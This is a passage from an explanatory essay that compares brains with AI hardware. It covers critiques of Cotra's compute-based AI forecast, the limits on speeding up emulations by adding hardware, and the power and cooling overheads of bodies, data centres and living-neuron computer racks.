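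Cotra based her estimate of how fast software improves mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast because she thought progress would be faster on narrow, well-defined tests than towards human-level AI. Later research found instead that software improves faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains are still available. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of the forecast least.

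In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, and the predicted date moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. This is reasonable, but until 2030 the corrected date can only be compared with what most experts now expect, which is a weaker test than comparing it with what happens. The original forecast was also too confident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that it treated important growth rates as single fixed numbers, with no allowance for error.

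Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected a social reason for the forecast's late date. One argued that if the inputs had given a date that sounded absurd in 2020, Cotra might have unconsciously adjusted them until the answer seemed reasonable. The reader noted that in 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, attributing the change more to further thought and discussion than to new events. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the software figure, because only one suitable study existed. Neither side could prove its case, but the exchange shows that a model with this many uncertain inputs can produce a wide range of dates.

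In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned how Cotra got from the brain's computation to AI's. Cotra assumed that AI software in 2020 needed about 300 times as much computation as the brain to do the same work, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. She also used the energy efficiency of a graphics processor. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2040, or in 2000, when AI software was very different, so they contain almost no information about the AI of 2020.

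An error at this step hardly affects the date, because effective compute has grown so fast. At 10.7-fold a year, a factor of 300 takes less than two and a half years to make up. An error of a factor of 1,000 in Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would move the date by only about three years. By contrast, Alexander puts the whole gap the forecast had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at Cotra's growth rate and under 12 at the actual one. An accurate date would therefore be little evidence that the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s was correct.

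## Why hardware size does not fix the speed of thought

An AI's speed is roughly proportional to the size of the machine running it over part of the range of speeds, but this rule breaks down for very slow and very fast minds. The rule comes from estimates in FLOP/s, which suggest that if one machine can run an AI at brain speed, a machine twice as large should run it twice as fast.

### The case for proportional cost

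In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of an emulation's hardware would be roughly proportional to its speed. He thinks this probably holds for speeds from at least a million times slower than a person to at least a million times faster.

His reason is that the brain does an enormous number of slow things at once. Suppose one processor simulates a million neurons. If a second processor takes over half of them, each processor has half as much to do, so each time step takes half as long. Programmers could keep dividing the work until every neuron had its own processor. CerebroSim ran on one of the world's largest computers and spread its 86 billion neurons over 11.2 million processor cores. That is still about 7,700 neurons per core, so the work could have been divided much further.

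The chapter *Scales* estimates the speed up to which an emulation's cost would rise in proportion to its speed. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, an emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain. The limit would be lower if energy and cooling made such circuits too expensive to use. Current processors typically run at about 2 billion cycles a second, so 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the same program would run only 4,000 times faster than a brain. In the chapter's estimate, each further gain in speed beyond the proportional range would cost more than the last, up to a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

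### The memory floor

A slow emulation needs less arithmetic per second than a fast one but just as much memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, gives the example of two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs about twice as much computing power, but the contents of their minds take up the same space. The cost of running an emulation is therefore roughly

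cost = C × s + M

where s is its speed relative to a brain, C is the cost of the computing at brain speed, and M is the cost of the memory. Suppose C is $1,000 a day and M is $1. Slowing the emulation from brain speed to half of it cuts the bill from $1,001 to $501. Slowing it from a thousandth of brain speed to a two-thousandth saves only 50 cents, from $2 to $1.50.

Slowing down stops being worthwhile at around the speed where the two costs are equal, s = M/C. Grace reports that Hanson estimated this speed from the prices of the time as between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. An emulation running at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about one year.

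Such low speeds make sense only if the memory can be cheap and slow. By Cannell's method, a brain-sized network running at brain speed must read about 10¹⁴ bytes of synapse strengths per second. At a millionth of that speed, it would read 100 megabytes per second, which one hard disk can deliver if the data are in the right order. At brain speed, the data must be in much more expensive memory close to the processors.

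The smallest present-day machine with enough memory to hold the model therefore runs it much closer to brain speed than Hanson's figures imply. Memory set the minimum machine size for both Kimi K3 and the full CerebroSim model, so running either at a tenth of the speed would have required just as large a machine.

### A faster mind or more copies

Cannell, who estimates that a brain-sized network needs 1,000 GPUs, disputes that a mind's speed rises in proportion to its hardware. In a reply to a reader, he argued that a million GPUs would run a million copies of the network at brain speed, rather than one copy 1,000 times faster.

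His objection depends on the difference between latency, the time one chain of steps takes, and throughput, the total work done per second. More hardware raises throughput whenever there is enough separate work to do. It reduces latency only if the work within each step can be divided or the new hardware is faster.

A language model has to generate tokens in order because each token depends on the ones before it. At 101 tokens per second, K3 takes 99 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A thousand more servers would let many more people use the model, but each of them would still wait 99 seconds.

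Running many copies of an AI can shorten some jobs. Suppose an attempt at a problem takes an hour and has a 5% chance of success. A single copy that keeps trying needs 20 hours on average, whereas 100 copies that try independently have a 99.4% chance of finding a solution in the first hour. This works only if a correct answer is quick to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It doesn't help with a problem where each idea has to build on the last.

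Cannell's conclusion about GPUs follows from how long they take to read their memory. An RTX 4090 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 24 gigabytes once. A network that fills the memory of many such cards and uses every connection at every step can therefore take only about 40 steps per second. The arithmetic circuits are idle for part of each read, so the same cards can run more copies of the network at once.

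A single copy could still run faster if more cards shared the network. With ten times as many cards, each would hold a tenth as much and could read its share in 2.4 milliseconds. But the cards also have to exchange results after every step, and adding cards does not make the exchange ten times faster.

Even with a favourable layout, communication grows relative to arithmetic as more processors share the work. Suppose each processor simulates a small cube of brain tissue and sends signals only to neighbouring cubes, as real tissue does. If each cube is divided into a million smaller ones, each with its own processor, the arithmetic per processor falls by a factor of a million because it depends on the cube's volume. The signals crossing the cube's faces depend on surface area, so they fall by a factor of only 10,000. Each processor then has 100 times as much communication per unit of arithmetic.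 One copy would still run much faster, but perhaps not a million times faster.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot be divided limits how much faster it can run. If a fraction p of the running time can be shared among processors and the rest cannot, then using N times as many processors makes the program faster by a factor of

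1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

The table shows what happens when 99% of the work can be shared. The last column is for an operator who uses the extra hardware to run more copies instead.

| Amount of hardware | Speed of one copy | Copies at the original speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100 | 1,000,000 |

Speed increases almost in proportion to hardware size up to ten times the original hardware. At a thousand times, more than 90% of the extra capacity is wasted if it serves only one copy. A test with ten times as much hardware would show little sign of this waste.

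The brain has no obvious central part that all its neurons must wait for, so in a simulation, the share of work that cannot be split among processors could be very small. But thinking also happens in sequential stages. Cannell notes that people recognise what they see, and do other mental tasks, in 0.1 to 1 second. Each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so these tasks take only about a dozen to a hundred stages. More processors can shorten a stage, but it still cannot start until the previous one has finished.

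A short deadline can also require a bigger machine. A program with 200 processor cycles to calculate a sine can use a formula and needs almost no memory. With ten cycles it needs a table of stored answers, and with two it needs an enormous table. Neurons are so slow that the brain has time for only a few steps in a row, which may be part of the reason it needs so many neurons. A computer with much faster parts could perhaps do the same thinking in more steps with less hardware. Cannell doubts that this would help much, because a processor that works through a large memory piece by piece spends most of its time and energy fetching data.

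### What measurements show

Engineers test how well a program uses extra processors in two ways. Weak scaling measures whether the running time stays the same when the problem grows with the machine, and strong scaling measures whether a fixed problem runs faster on a larger machine. Feng and colleagues did both tests with CerebroSim. In the weak-scaling test, 128 times as many nodes simulated a model 128 times as large with 91% efficiency, or 77% when the time to set up and finish the run is included. That result shows that the program can handle bigger brains, but not whether extra hardware would make it run a given brain faster.

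The strong-scaling results are in the next table. Efficiency here is the increase in speed divided by the increase in hardware.

| Model | Nodes | Increase in hardware | Efficiency | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a brain | 576 to 9,216 | 16-fold | 90% | 14.4-fold |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4-fold | 93% | 3.7-fold |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 8-fold | 71% | 5.7-fold |
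| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4-fold | 94% | 3.8-fold |

The whole-brain result contradicts the strict form of Cannell's objection, because four times as many nodes ran one copy almost four times as fast. In the half-brain model, the gains began to shrink at the last doubling, from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes, which raised the speed by only about 50%.

Feng and colleagues attribute the drop in efficiency to the way the program overlaps communication with computing. Messages travel while the nodes compute, so they add almost no time as long as the computing takes longer. With more nodes, each has less to compute, and eventually the nodes finish before the messages arrive and have to wait. Efficiency therefore falls more steeply than under Amdahl's law. If 5.8% of the work could not be divided among the nodes, that law would give the measured 71% at eight times the hardware, but only 85% at four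 times, where the team measured 93%.

The whole-brain model's efficiency of 94% would therefore probably drop on a larger machine. On 36,864 nodes, the model would have as few neurons per node as the half-brain model had on 18,432, where efficiency also dropped. Efficiency seems to depend on the number of nodes exchanging messages as well as the work per node, since the quarter-brain model had just as few neurons per node on 9,216 nodes and still reached 90%.

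*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected results from many teams that ran the same, much smaller model on different machines. The model, published in 2014, represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with around 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. A slowdown below 1 means the model ran faster than a living brain.

| Machine | Year | Slowdown | Energy per arriving spike, microjoules |
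|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Intel nodes | 2018 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 12 Intel nodes | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 AMD node | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 AMD nodes | 2022 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| IBM INC-3000, 345 nodes | 2022 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 RTX 4090 card | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| neuroAIx, 35 boards | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Quadrupling the number of Intel nodes made the model run only 1.9 times as fast and used 1.7 times as much energy for the same work. Two AMD nodes were only 1.3 times as fast as one. Across different designs, the number of parts is almost useless for predicting speed. A single gaming card nearly matched the speed of a machine with 345 nodes, and a system of 35 boards was five times as fast as either.

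The IBM and neuroAIx machines use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular task. The neuroAIx team also added long-distance links between boards so that messages needed fewer relays. The model's time steps are a tenth of a millisecond, so at 20 times real-time speed each step takes 5 microseconds. Senk and colleagues note that current programs for ordinary processors take longer to communicate between nodes than neuroAIx takes to run the whole simulation.

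Software can matter more than the number or type of chips. In 2018, SpiNNaker, a machine designed at Manchester to simulate brains, ran the model 20 times slower than real time. A year later it ran the model in real time. The team had used twice as many boards, with the same chips, but most of the gain came from a better way of dividing the neurons among the chips.

Speed comes closer to rising in proportion to hardware when the extra hardware is on the same chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip rises with the square of the reduction in their size, so if speed is proportional to that number, halving their size should make a simulation four times as fast. Senk and colleagues found that results for ordinary processors and graphics cards follow this trend well, though some of the gain came from better software. Signals on a single chip travel a few centimetres at most and do not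 have to pass through a network.

All these machines ran a model with about a millionth of the brain's neurons. No human-scale run is known to have reached brain speed.

### The limit from distance

Signals take time to cross a machine, which limits how fast a large one can think. In the brain, a signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of tissue. An emulation that runs k times faster than a brain has to deliver the equivalent signal in 15/k milliseconds. Signals in a cable travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light, so the greatest distance they can cover in that time is

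200,000 km/s × 0.015 s / k = 3,000 km / k

| Speed relative to a brain | Time for the signal | Distance covered in a cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 milliseconds | 3,000 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 15 microseconds | 3 kilometres |
| 1 million | 15 nanoseconds | 3 metres |
| 100 million | 0.15 nanoseconds | 3 centimetres |

A machine running at brain speed could fill a computer room or even be split between two countries, but one running a million times faster would have to fit within about 3 metres.

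*Scales* gives the same limit as a ratio of signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them 1 million to 300 million times faster, at about half the speed of light. This ratio is the greatest possible speedup for an emulation the size of a brain, if signal delays are the only limit. The lower figure is safer, because the brain may depend on its fastest fibres for tasks where timing matters. The limit falls in proportion to the machine's width. A computer 30 metres across is 200 times as wide as a brain, so the lower figure falls from 1 million to about 5,000.

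Real networks have a lower speed limit than the cables alone would set, because switches and network interfaces add more delay than the cables do. On LineShine, one hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel more than 200 metres along a cable. If a simulation has steps of a tenth of a millisecond and has to exchange spikes after each one, the hop alone limits it to about 93 times brain speed. A program could exchange spikes less often, since most spikes in the brain take many steps to arrive, but neurons with very short delays between them would have to be on the same node.

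Builders could shorten the distances by packing the parts more tightly, but the heat would then be harder to remove. Cannell estimates that an efficient artificial brain using 10 watts at brain speed would need about 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. At that power, a brain-sized device would become hotter than the surface of the sun if it could lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. Pumped water could remove the heat in principle, since a flow of one cubic metre per second carries away about 400 megawatts when warmed from 0 to 100 °C. But the pipes take up space, which pushes the parts further apart. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill roughly half the volume of a city of emulations.

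Delays would also affect conversations between fast minds. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally. This fits a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, which would shrink to a tenth of a millisecond at 1,000 times the speed. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time.

### How errors multiply

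An estimate of how many chips an AI needs for a given speed has to combine uncertainties about the brain with uncertainties about how efficiently a program uses the chips. For a program that imitates spikes, the estimate might have five uncertain factors: the number of synapses, the rate of spikes, the operations per spike, the share of a chip's arithmetic speed that the program can use, and the loss from dividing the work among many chips.

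Suppose each factor has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, which means that it is typically off by a factor of about three. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the result is

0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12 orders of magnitude

For a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is 1.84 orders of magnitude, or 69-fold, in each direction, so the top of the range is nearly 5,000 times the bottom (69 × 69). Measuring one of the five factors perfectly would narrow the range only to about 2,000-fold. If the errors all went the same way instead of being independent, the range would be about 170 million-fold.

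This arithmetic covers errors in the size of each factor, but not disagreement about which details of the brain matter, where people would use different formulas. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that simple neuron models are enough and require 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a 20% chance that detailed ones are necessary and require 10²¹. The ordinary average is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the average in orders of magnitude is about 10¹⁶, but the person considers neither figure likely. It is more informative to give a separate estimate for each assumption, as Sandberg and Bostrom did for their levels of detail.

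There is also no agreed unit for the speed of thought. Slowdown relative to the brain is a natural measure for an emulation, because the program and the brain go through the same activity, but other AI systems have no equivalent. Clock speed is misleading because a GPU runs about a billion cycles a second and a neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, but the GPU needs many cycles for each step of a large network. Speed on tasks depends on the task and the time allowed, as METR's comparison of AI agents with human experts showed. How much hardware an AI needs to think ten times as fast as a person therefore depends on the task and on how good the result must be, so an estimate has to specify both.

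### What a rough estimate can settle

Even a rough Fermi estimate is useful when the answer is far from the threshold. At brain speed, signals have time to travel 3,000 kilometres, about 100,000 times the width of a 30-metre machine room. No plausible error in the estimated speed of nerve signals would make the room too large for a machine to run at brain speed.

The same method shows that a machine like LineShine could not run a brain-like network a million times faster than a person, however many nodes it had. A signal would have 15 nanoseconds to cross the machine, and a single network hop takes about 70 times as long. This conclusion depends only on delays that engineers and neuroscientists have measured, not on the number of operations per synapse. The limit applies only to designs that exchange signals as often as a brain does, and a different kind of AI might need less communication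 across the machine.

This kind of estimate cannot settle the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell, because its 5,000-fold range is wider than the 1,000-fold difference between one gaming card and 1,000 processors.

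## Power, cooling and upkeep: the body compared with the data centre

Dividing an AI server's power by the brain's 20 watts gives a misleading ratio, because the server's figure includes its fans and power supplies while the brain's leaves out the heart that pumps its blood. A brain cannot work for long without a heart, lungs, gut, liver and skin, just as a chip cannot work without power conversion and cooling. These are support systems, which keep the thinking hardware working without doing the thinking. (Whether the body also does some of the thinking is a separate question.)

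### What the body supplies

A person sitting quietly gives off about 100 watts of heat. Food intake gives nearly the same figure, since 2,000 kilocalories a day is 8.4 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 97 watts. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight, so a 1.4-kilogram brain corresponds to a body of about 70 kilograms. Counting the whole body instead of the brain alone therefore multiplies the power by 5 and the mass by 50.

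| Need | In a person | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Gut and liver turn food into glucose, which the blood carries | Grid connection, transformers and power supplies |
| Oxygen | Lungs and blood | None at the chips, but a power station that burns fuel takes in air |
| Heat removal | Blood, skin and sweat | Fans, liquid coolant, chillers and cooling towers |
| Waste removal | Lungs, kidneys and liver | None at the chips, but the power station has a chimney |
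| Protection | Skull and immune system | Building, fire suppression, guards and backup power |
| Repair | Cells replace their own parts | Technicians replace failed parts |

Brain tissue is hard to cool because it uses about 14 watts per kilogram, while the rest of the body averages 1.2. In his blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, gives the brain's blood flow as 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute. A millilitre of blood absorbs about 3.8 joules for each degree it warms, so carrying away the brain's 20 watts of heat warms the blood by 0.3 to 0.4 °C. Sandberg considers the cooling fairly tight, since the blood is already at body temperature when it arrives.

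The oxygen and waste rows of the table show that a body burns its own fuel. The brain's 20 watts is the energy in the glucose its cells burn, whereas a chip's wattage counts only the electricity it receives. A typical gas or coal plant burns about 2.5 units of fuel energy to make one unit of electricity, so a chip that draws 1,000 watts from such a plant uses about 2,500 watts when measured by fuel, as the brain is.

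### Power usage effectiveness

Data-centre operators measure the power their support systems use with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total power entering the facility / power reaching the computers

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1 would mean that no power went to cooling, lighting or conversion losses. The Uptime Institute's survey of operators found an average of 1.56 in 2024, which means 56 watts went to these other uses for every 100 watts that reached a computer. Google reported 1.09 for its own data centres.

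The ratio leaves out water. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporation, as people do. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a facility that relied on evaporation alone would use about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, a survey by Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026), reports that operators in dry regions now put saving water ahead of improving their PUE.

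For the brain, the equivalent ratio is the body's 100 watts divided by the brain's 20, or 5. A data centre with that ratio would be very wasteful, but the body also moves, senses, fights infection and reproduces. When somebody cycles hard, the body's power may rise to 500 watts while the brain's hardly changes. The ratio then rises to 25, although the brain needs no more support than before.

A fairer ratio would count only the brain's share of the energy used by the organs that serve it. Suppose the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and gut use half of the body's 100 watts. The brain uses 20 watts, a fifth of the body's total, so suppose it also needs a fifth of these organs' work, or 10 watts. The ratio is then (20 + 10)/20, or 1.5, about the same as the average data centre's. But one brain still needs a whole set of organs, much as one user of a large language model needs a whole server if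 nobody else is sharing it.

PUE also counts everything inside a computer's case as computing, including the fans, so it doesn't show how much power goes to supporting parts. In BrainScaleS-2, a machine at Heidelberg University whose analogue circuits imitate neurons, each analogue chip contributes less than 1 watt, but a drawer holding four of them draws up to 120 watts from the wall, according to *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (Stradmann, Ilmberger and colleagues, 2025). The rest goes to digital chips that pass data in and out, control computers, a network switch, fans and power supplies. The full machine has eight drawers, so it draws up to 960 watts, of which the analogue chips account for less than 32. Researchers run their experiments through an ordinary computer cluster with a power budget of 30 kilowatts.

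In an AI server, the chips take a much larger share of the power. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki report that a Blackwell Ultra chip draws up to 1,400 watts, so the eight chips in the server that runs Kimi K3 account for up to 11.2 of its 14.5 kilowatts.

The brain also uses energy for its own upkeep. Sandberg estimates that spikes take about 13% of its energy, the release and recycling of chemical signals about 1%, and maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells another 38%. If only the 14% for spikes and chemical signals counts as computing, the brain computes on 2.8 watts, and the body's ratio of total power to computing power is 36 instead of 5.

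### Matching the boundaries

A fair comparison must include the same kinds of support on both sides. The next table makes this comparison at three levels, with K3's server used by one person or shared by 64.

| What counts | Person | K3's server | Ratio, one user | Ratio, each of 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain against chips | 20 watts | 11.2 kilowatts | 560 | 9 |
| Body against facility | 100 watts | 22.6 kilowatts | 230 | 3.5 |
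| Person and food supply against facility and power station | about 1 kilowatt | 57 kilowatts | 57 | 0.9 |

The facility figure assumes the average PUE of 1.56. At Google's 1.09, it would be 15.8 kilowatts. The last row assumes the power station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. It also assumes farms, fertiliser plants, food factories, lorries and kitchens use about ten units of fuel energy for each unit of food energy eaten, a common rough estimate for the United States. For a subsistence farmer with no machinery, the person's figure would be much closer to 100 watts.

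The gap in power use between a server and a person narrows when the comparison includes more of what supports the chips and the brain, because people have more overhead than servers do. Including everything from the chips to the power station multiplies the server's power by 5, while including everything from the brain to the food supply multiplies the person's by 50. By the widest count, one user's share of a busy server uses about as much energy as a person.

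This count leaves out the energy used by the factories that make the chips. The human equivalent is the energy used in growing up. Someone who eats for 20 years before starting work and then works for 40 adds half to the energy used during the working years. The server would use about 635,000 kilowatt-hours in five years of continuous running. To add half to that, factories would have to use around 1,900 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of server, more than 100 times what it takes to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, so manufacturing probably adds a smaller proportion. Training the model is also comparable to growing up, but the energy it takes is divided among all the model's copies.

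These figures also leave out sunlight. Crops store roughly 1% of the solar energy that falls on them, so 100 watts of food requires about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Anyone who counts this as part of the person's power use should also count the sunlight that falls on the data centre's solar panels.

The same machine can look more or less efficient depending on whether its power use is compared with that of the brain or the whole body. Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network might use a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy. Taking the brain's power as 10 watts, Cannell described this as 100 times worse than the brain but only 10 times worse than the whole body. With the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain, it would be 50 times worse than the brain.

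Cannell elsewhere puts a GPU alone at about 300 watts, so the kilowatt seems to include the rest of the computer. If it leaves out the building's cooling, an average facility would bring the total to 1.56 kilowatts. The possible ratios are then:

| Power per copy | Against a 10-watt brain | Against a 100-watt body |
|---|---|---|
| GPU alone, 300 watts | 30 | 3 |
| Whole computer, 1 kilowatt | 100 | 10 |
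| Computer and facility, 1.56 kilowatts | 156 | 16 |

In the matched comparisons, the GPU uses 30 times as much power as the brain, and the facility uses 16 times as much as the body. Mismatched comparisons can make AI look more efficient, as with the GPU and the body (3 times), or less efficient, as with the facility and the brain (156 times).

### Krauss's ten terawatts

Errors about how much computing a mind needs can be far larger than errors about which parts of the body or data centre to count. In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) argued that thinking computers were a long way off because of their power needs. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using. He put the brain at 10 watts, so computers had to become 10¹²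 times more efficient to match it. That would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

Sandberg replied to this argument in his blog post. He worked backwards from the 10 terawatts to find how much computing Krauss must have had in mind. Computers in use at the time used an average of about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With GPUs, at about 1 nanojoule per operation, it would power 10²². Both figures are higher than most estimates for the brain, and even the lower one is 400,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough. Sandberg also pointed out that the energy per operation had been halving every 1.57 years, not every three. At that rate, 40 doublings of efficiency take 63 years.

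Comparing the computer with the 100-watt body would have reduced Krauss's gap by a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, or 10 of his 120 years. Replacing 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second with 10¹⁵ would have removed 18.6 doublings, or 56 years.

Sandberg's main objection was that a machine could use much less energy than a person to do the same mental task. For example, a simple neuron model by Izhikevich behaves much like the Hodgkin–Huxley model but takes about a hundredth of the computation. Special-purpose chips can save another factor of 10 to 100. The way a task is carried out matters even more. A person might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, because people have to handle each item with slow, general-purpose thought, while a computer can sort it almost instantly.

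Hardware has since become much more efficient. The JUPITER supercomputer does 63 billion FLOP/s per watt, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki. At that efficiency, 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 6 gigawatts, and 10¹⁵ would take 16 kilowatts. K3 writes programs and answers questions on a 14.5-kilowatt server, and Krauss's computer would use about 700 million times as much power. K3 can't do everything a person can, but Krauss's figure would be right only if the missing abilities accounted for nearly all of that difference.

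### Racks of living neurons

A person's brain grows together with the organs that support it, but machines can now keep human neurons alive outside a body. On 6 August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school showed visitors a rack of 20 computers containing living human neurons. NUS Medicine (2026) describes it as the first independently operated rack of its kind. The school's partners are DayOne, which runs data centres, and Cortical Labs, the Melbourne start-up that makes and sells the computers, called CL1s.

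The neurons come from stem cells and grow across a silicon chip that sends them electrical pulses and records their spikes. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 800,000 neurons per culture and 64 electrodes on 8 square millimetres. Twenty such cultures would contain 16 million neurons, the number in Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026). That total is an estimate and may be closer to a maximum. A culture that Cortical Labs connected to the video game Doom had only 200,000 neurons, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

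Each CL1 has its own life-support system. In Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, lists its parts as waste filters, temperature control, gas mixing and pumps. These do the work of the kidneys, skin, lungs and heart. The system has no equivalent of the gut, so technicians in Singapore bring gases and a fresh mixture of sugar and nutrients every three days. The company says the neurons can live for up to six months.

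The company says each unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, according to *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026). ChannelLife gives almost the same range for a rack of 30 units, so Singapore's 20 units probably use between 500 and 700 watts.

The neurons themselves use hardly any of the CL1's 25 watts. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, an average of 0.23 billionths of a watt each. At that rate, the CL1's 800,000 neurons need about 0.2 milliwatts, and the whole unit uses about 130,000 times as much. Cultured neurons may need more power than the average brain cell, but even if they needed ten times as much, the unit would still use 13,000 times what its neurons need. The human body uses 5 times as much power as its brain. Some of the 25 watts goes to a touchscreen and the computer that records the spikes, rather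 than to life support.

Tom's Hardware reports that the company's chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, said the CL1 needs less energy than a handheld calculator. He may have been counting only the living tissue, for which the claim is plausible, because it can't be true of a 25-watt machine.

If each unit kept its present size and power, matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 107,000 units and 2.7 megawatts. Larger cultures should use less power per neuron, since one pump or heater could serve many more cells, as happens in the body. DayOne is considering expanding to as many as 1,000 units, after tests of performance and efficiency. A thousand units would draw about 25 kilowatts, more than K3's server, and hold 800 million neurons, less than 1% of the number in a brain.

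The cultures can learn simple tasks. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, connected 26 of them to a simulated creature that had to find food on a six-by-six grid. The neurons received a signal showing whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead or to the right. Over more than 4,000 hours, the team tried about 1,300 ways of turning this signal into electrical pulses and found 12 that led to consistent learning. With these settings, the neurons scored higher than a standard learning program given the same number of practice moves. The test did not match the two for energy use, so it is not evidence that living neurons do more useful work per watt. A fair test of that would have to count the power used by the whole 25-watt unit.

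### Which boundary to use

Running costs should include everything the owner pays for. At the California price of $0.148 per kilowatt-hour used by Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, Cannell's 1-kilowatt copy would cost about $1,300 a year in electricity, or $2,000 with an average facility's overheads, plus the cost of the chips, building and staff. The body's 100 watts would cost $130 at the same price, but an employer pays the worker a wage instead. Using ten or twenty times as much energy as a body therefore puts a machine at little disadvantage against a worker with a salary of $50,000. Cannell similarly says that workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. This looks too high, since $50,000 is about 400 times the body's energy cost and 4,000 times that of a 10-watt brain.

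A comparison of portability should count everything that has to travel. K3's server weighs 120 times as much as a brain but only 2.4 times as much as a body, so by mass alone it seems almost portable. Power is the greater obstacle. Lithium-ion cells store about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, so the server would need 58 kilograms of them for each hour, or 1.4 tonnes for a day, not counting the power for external cooling. A body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which it can take from about 270 grams of fat. But a robot does not have to carry its server. At brain speed a signal has time to cross thousands of kilometres of cable, so the server could stay in a data centre and the robot could carry only motors, sensors and a radio.

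The smallest physically possible amount of hardware depends on whether the machine has to support itself. The brain thinks with 1.4 kilograms of matter and 20 watts, but the body supplies its fuel and removes its heat and waste, so the brain is not evidence that a self-sufficient machine can be that small. The working example of a self-sufficient machine is a whole person, who need not weigh 70 kilograms. A six-year-old weighs about 20 kilograms and has a brain close to adult size.

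Neither the brain's power use nor the body's is a lower limit on the power needed for thinking. Sandberg cites work by Monteforte and Wolf, who found that networks of simple model neurons lose about one bit of information per spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. By Landauer's principle, erasing bits at that rate needs a minimum of less than a billionth of a watt, more than ten orders of magnitude below what the brain uses. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to this minimum, and real neurons may lose more information than the model neurons do. Still, the brain's use of 20 watts reflects how cells work more than any known physical limit on thinking.

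## Whether the body does part of the thinking

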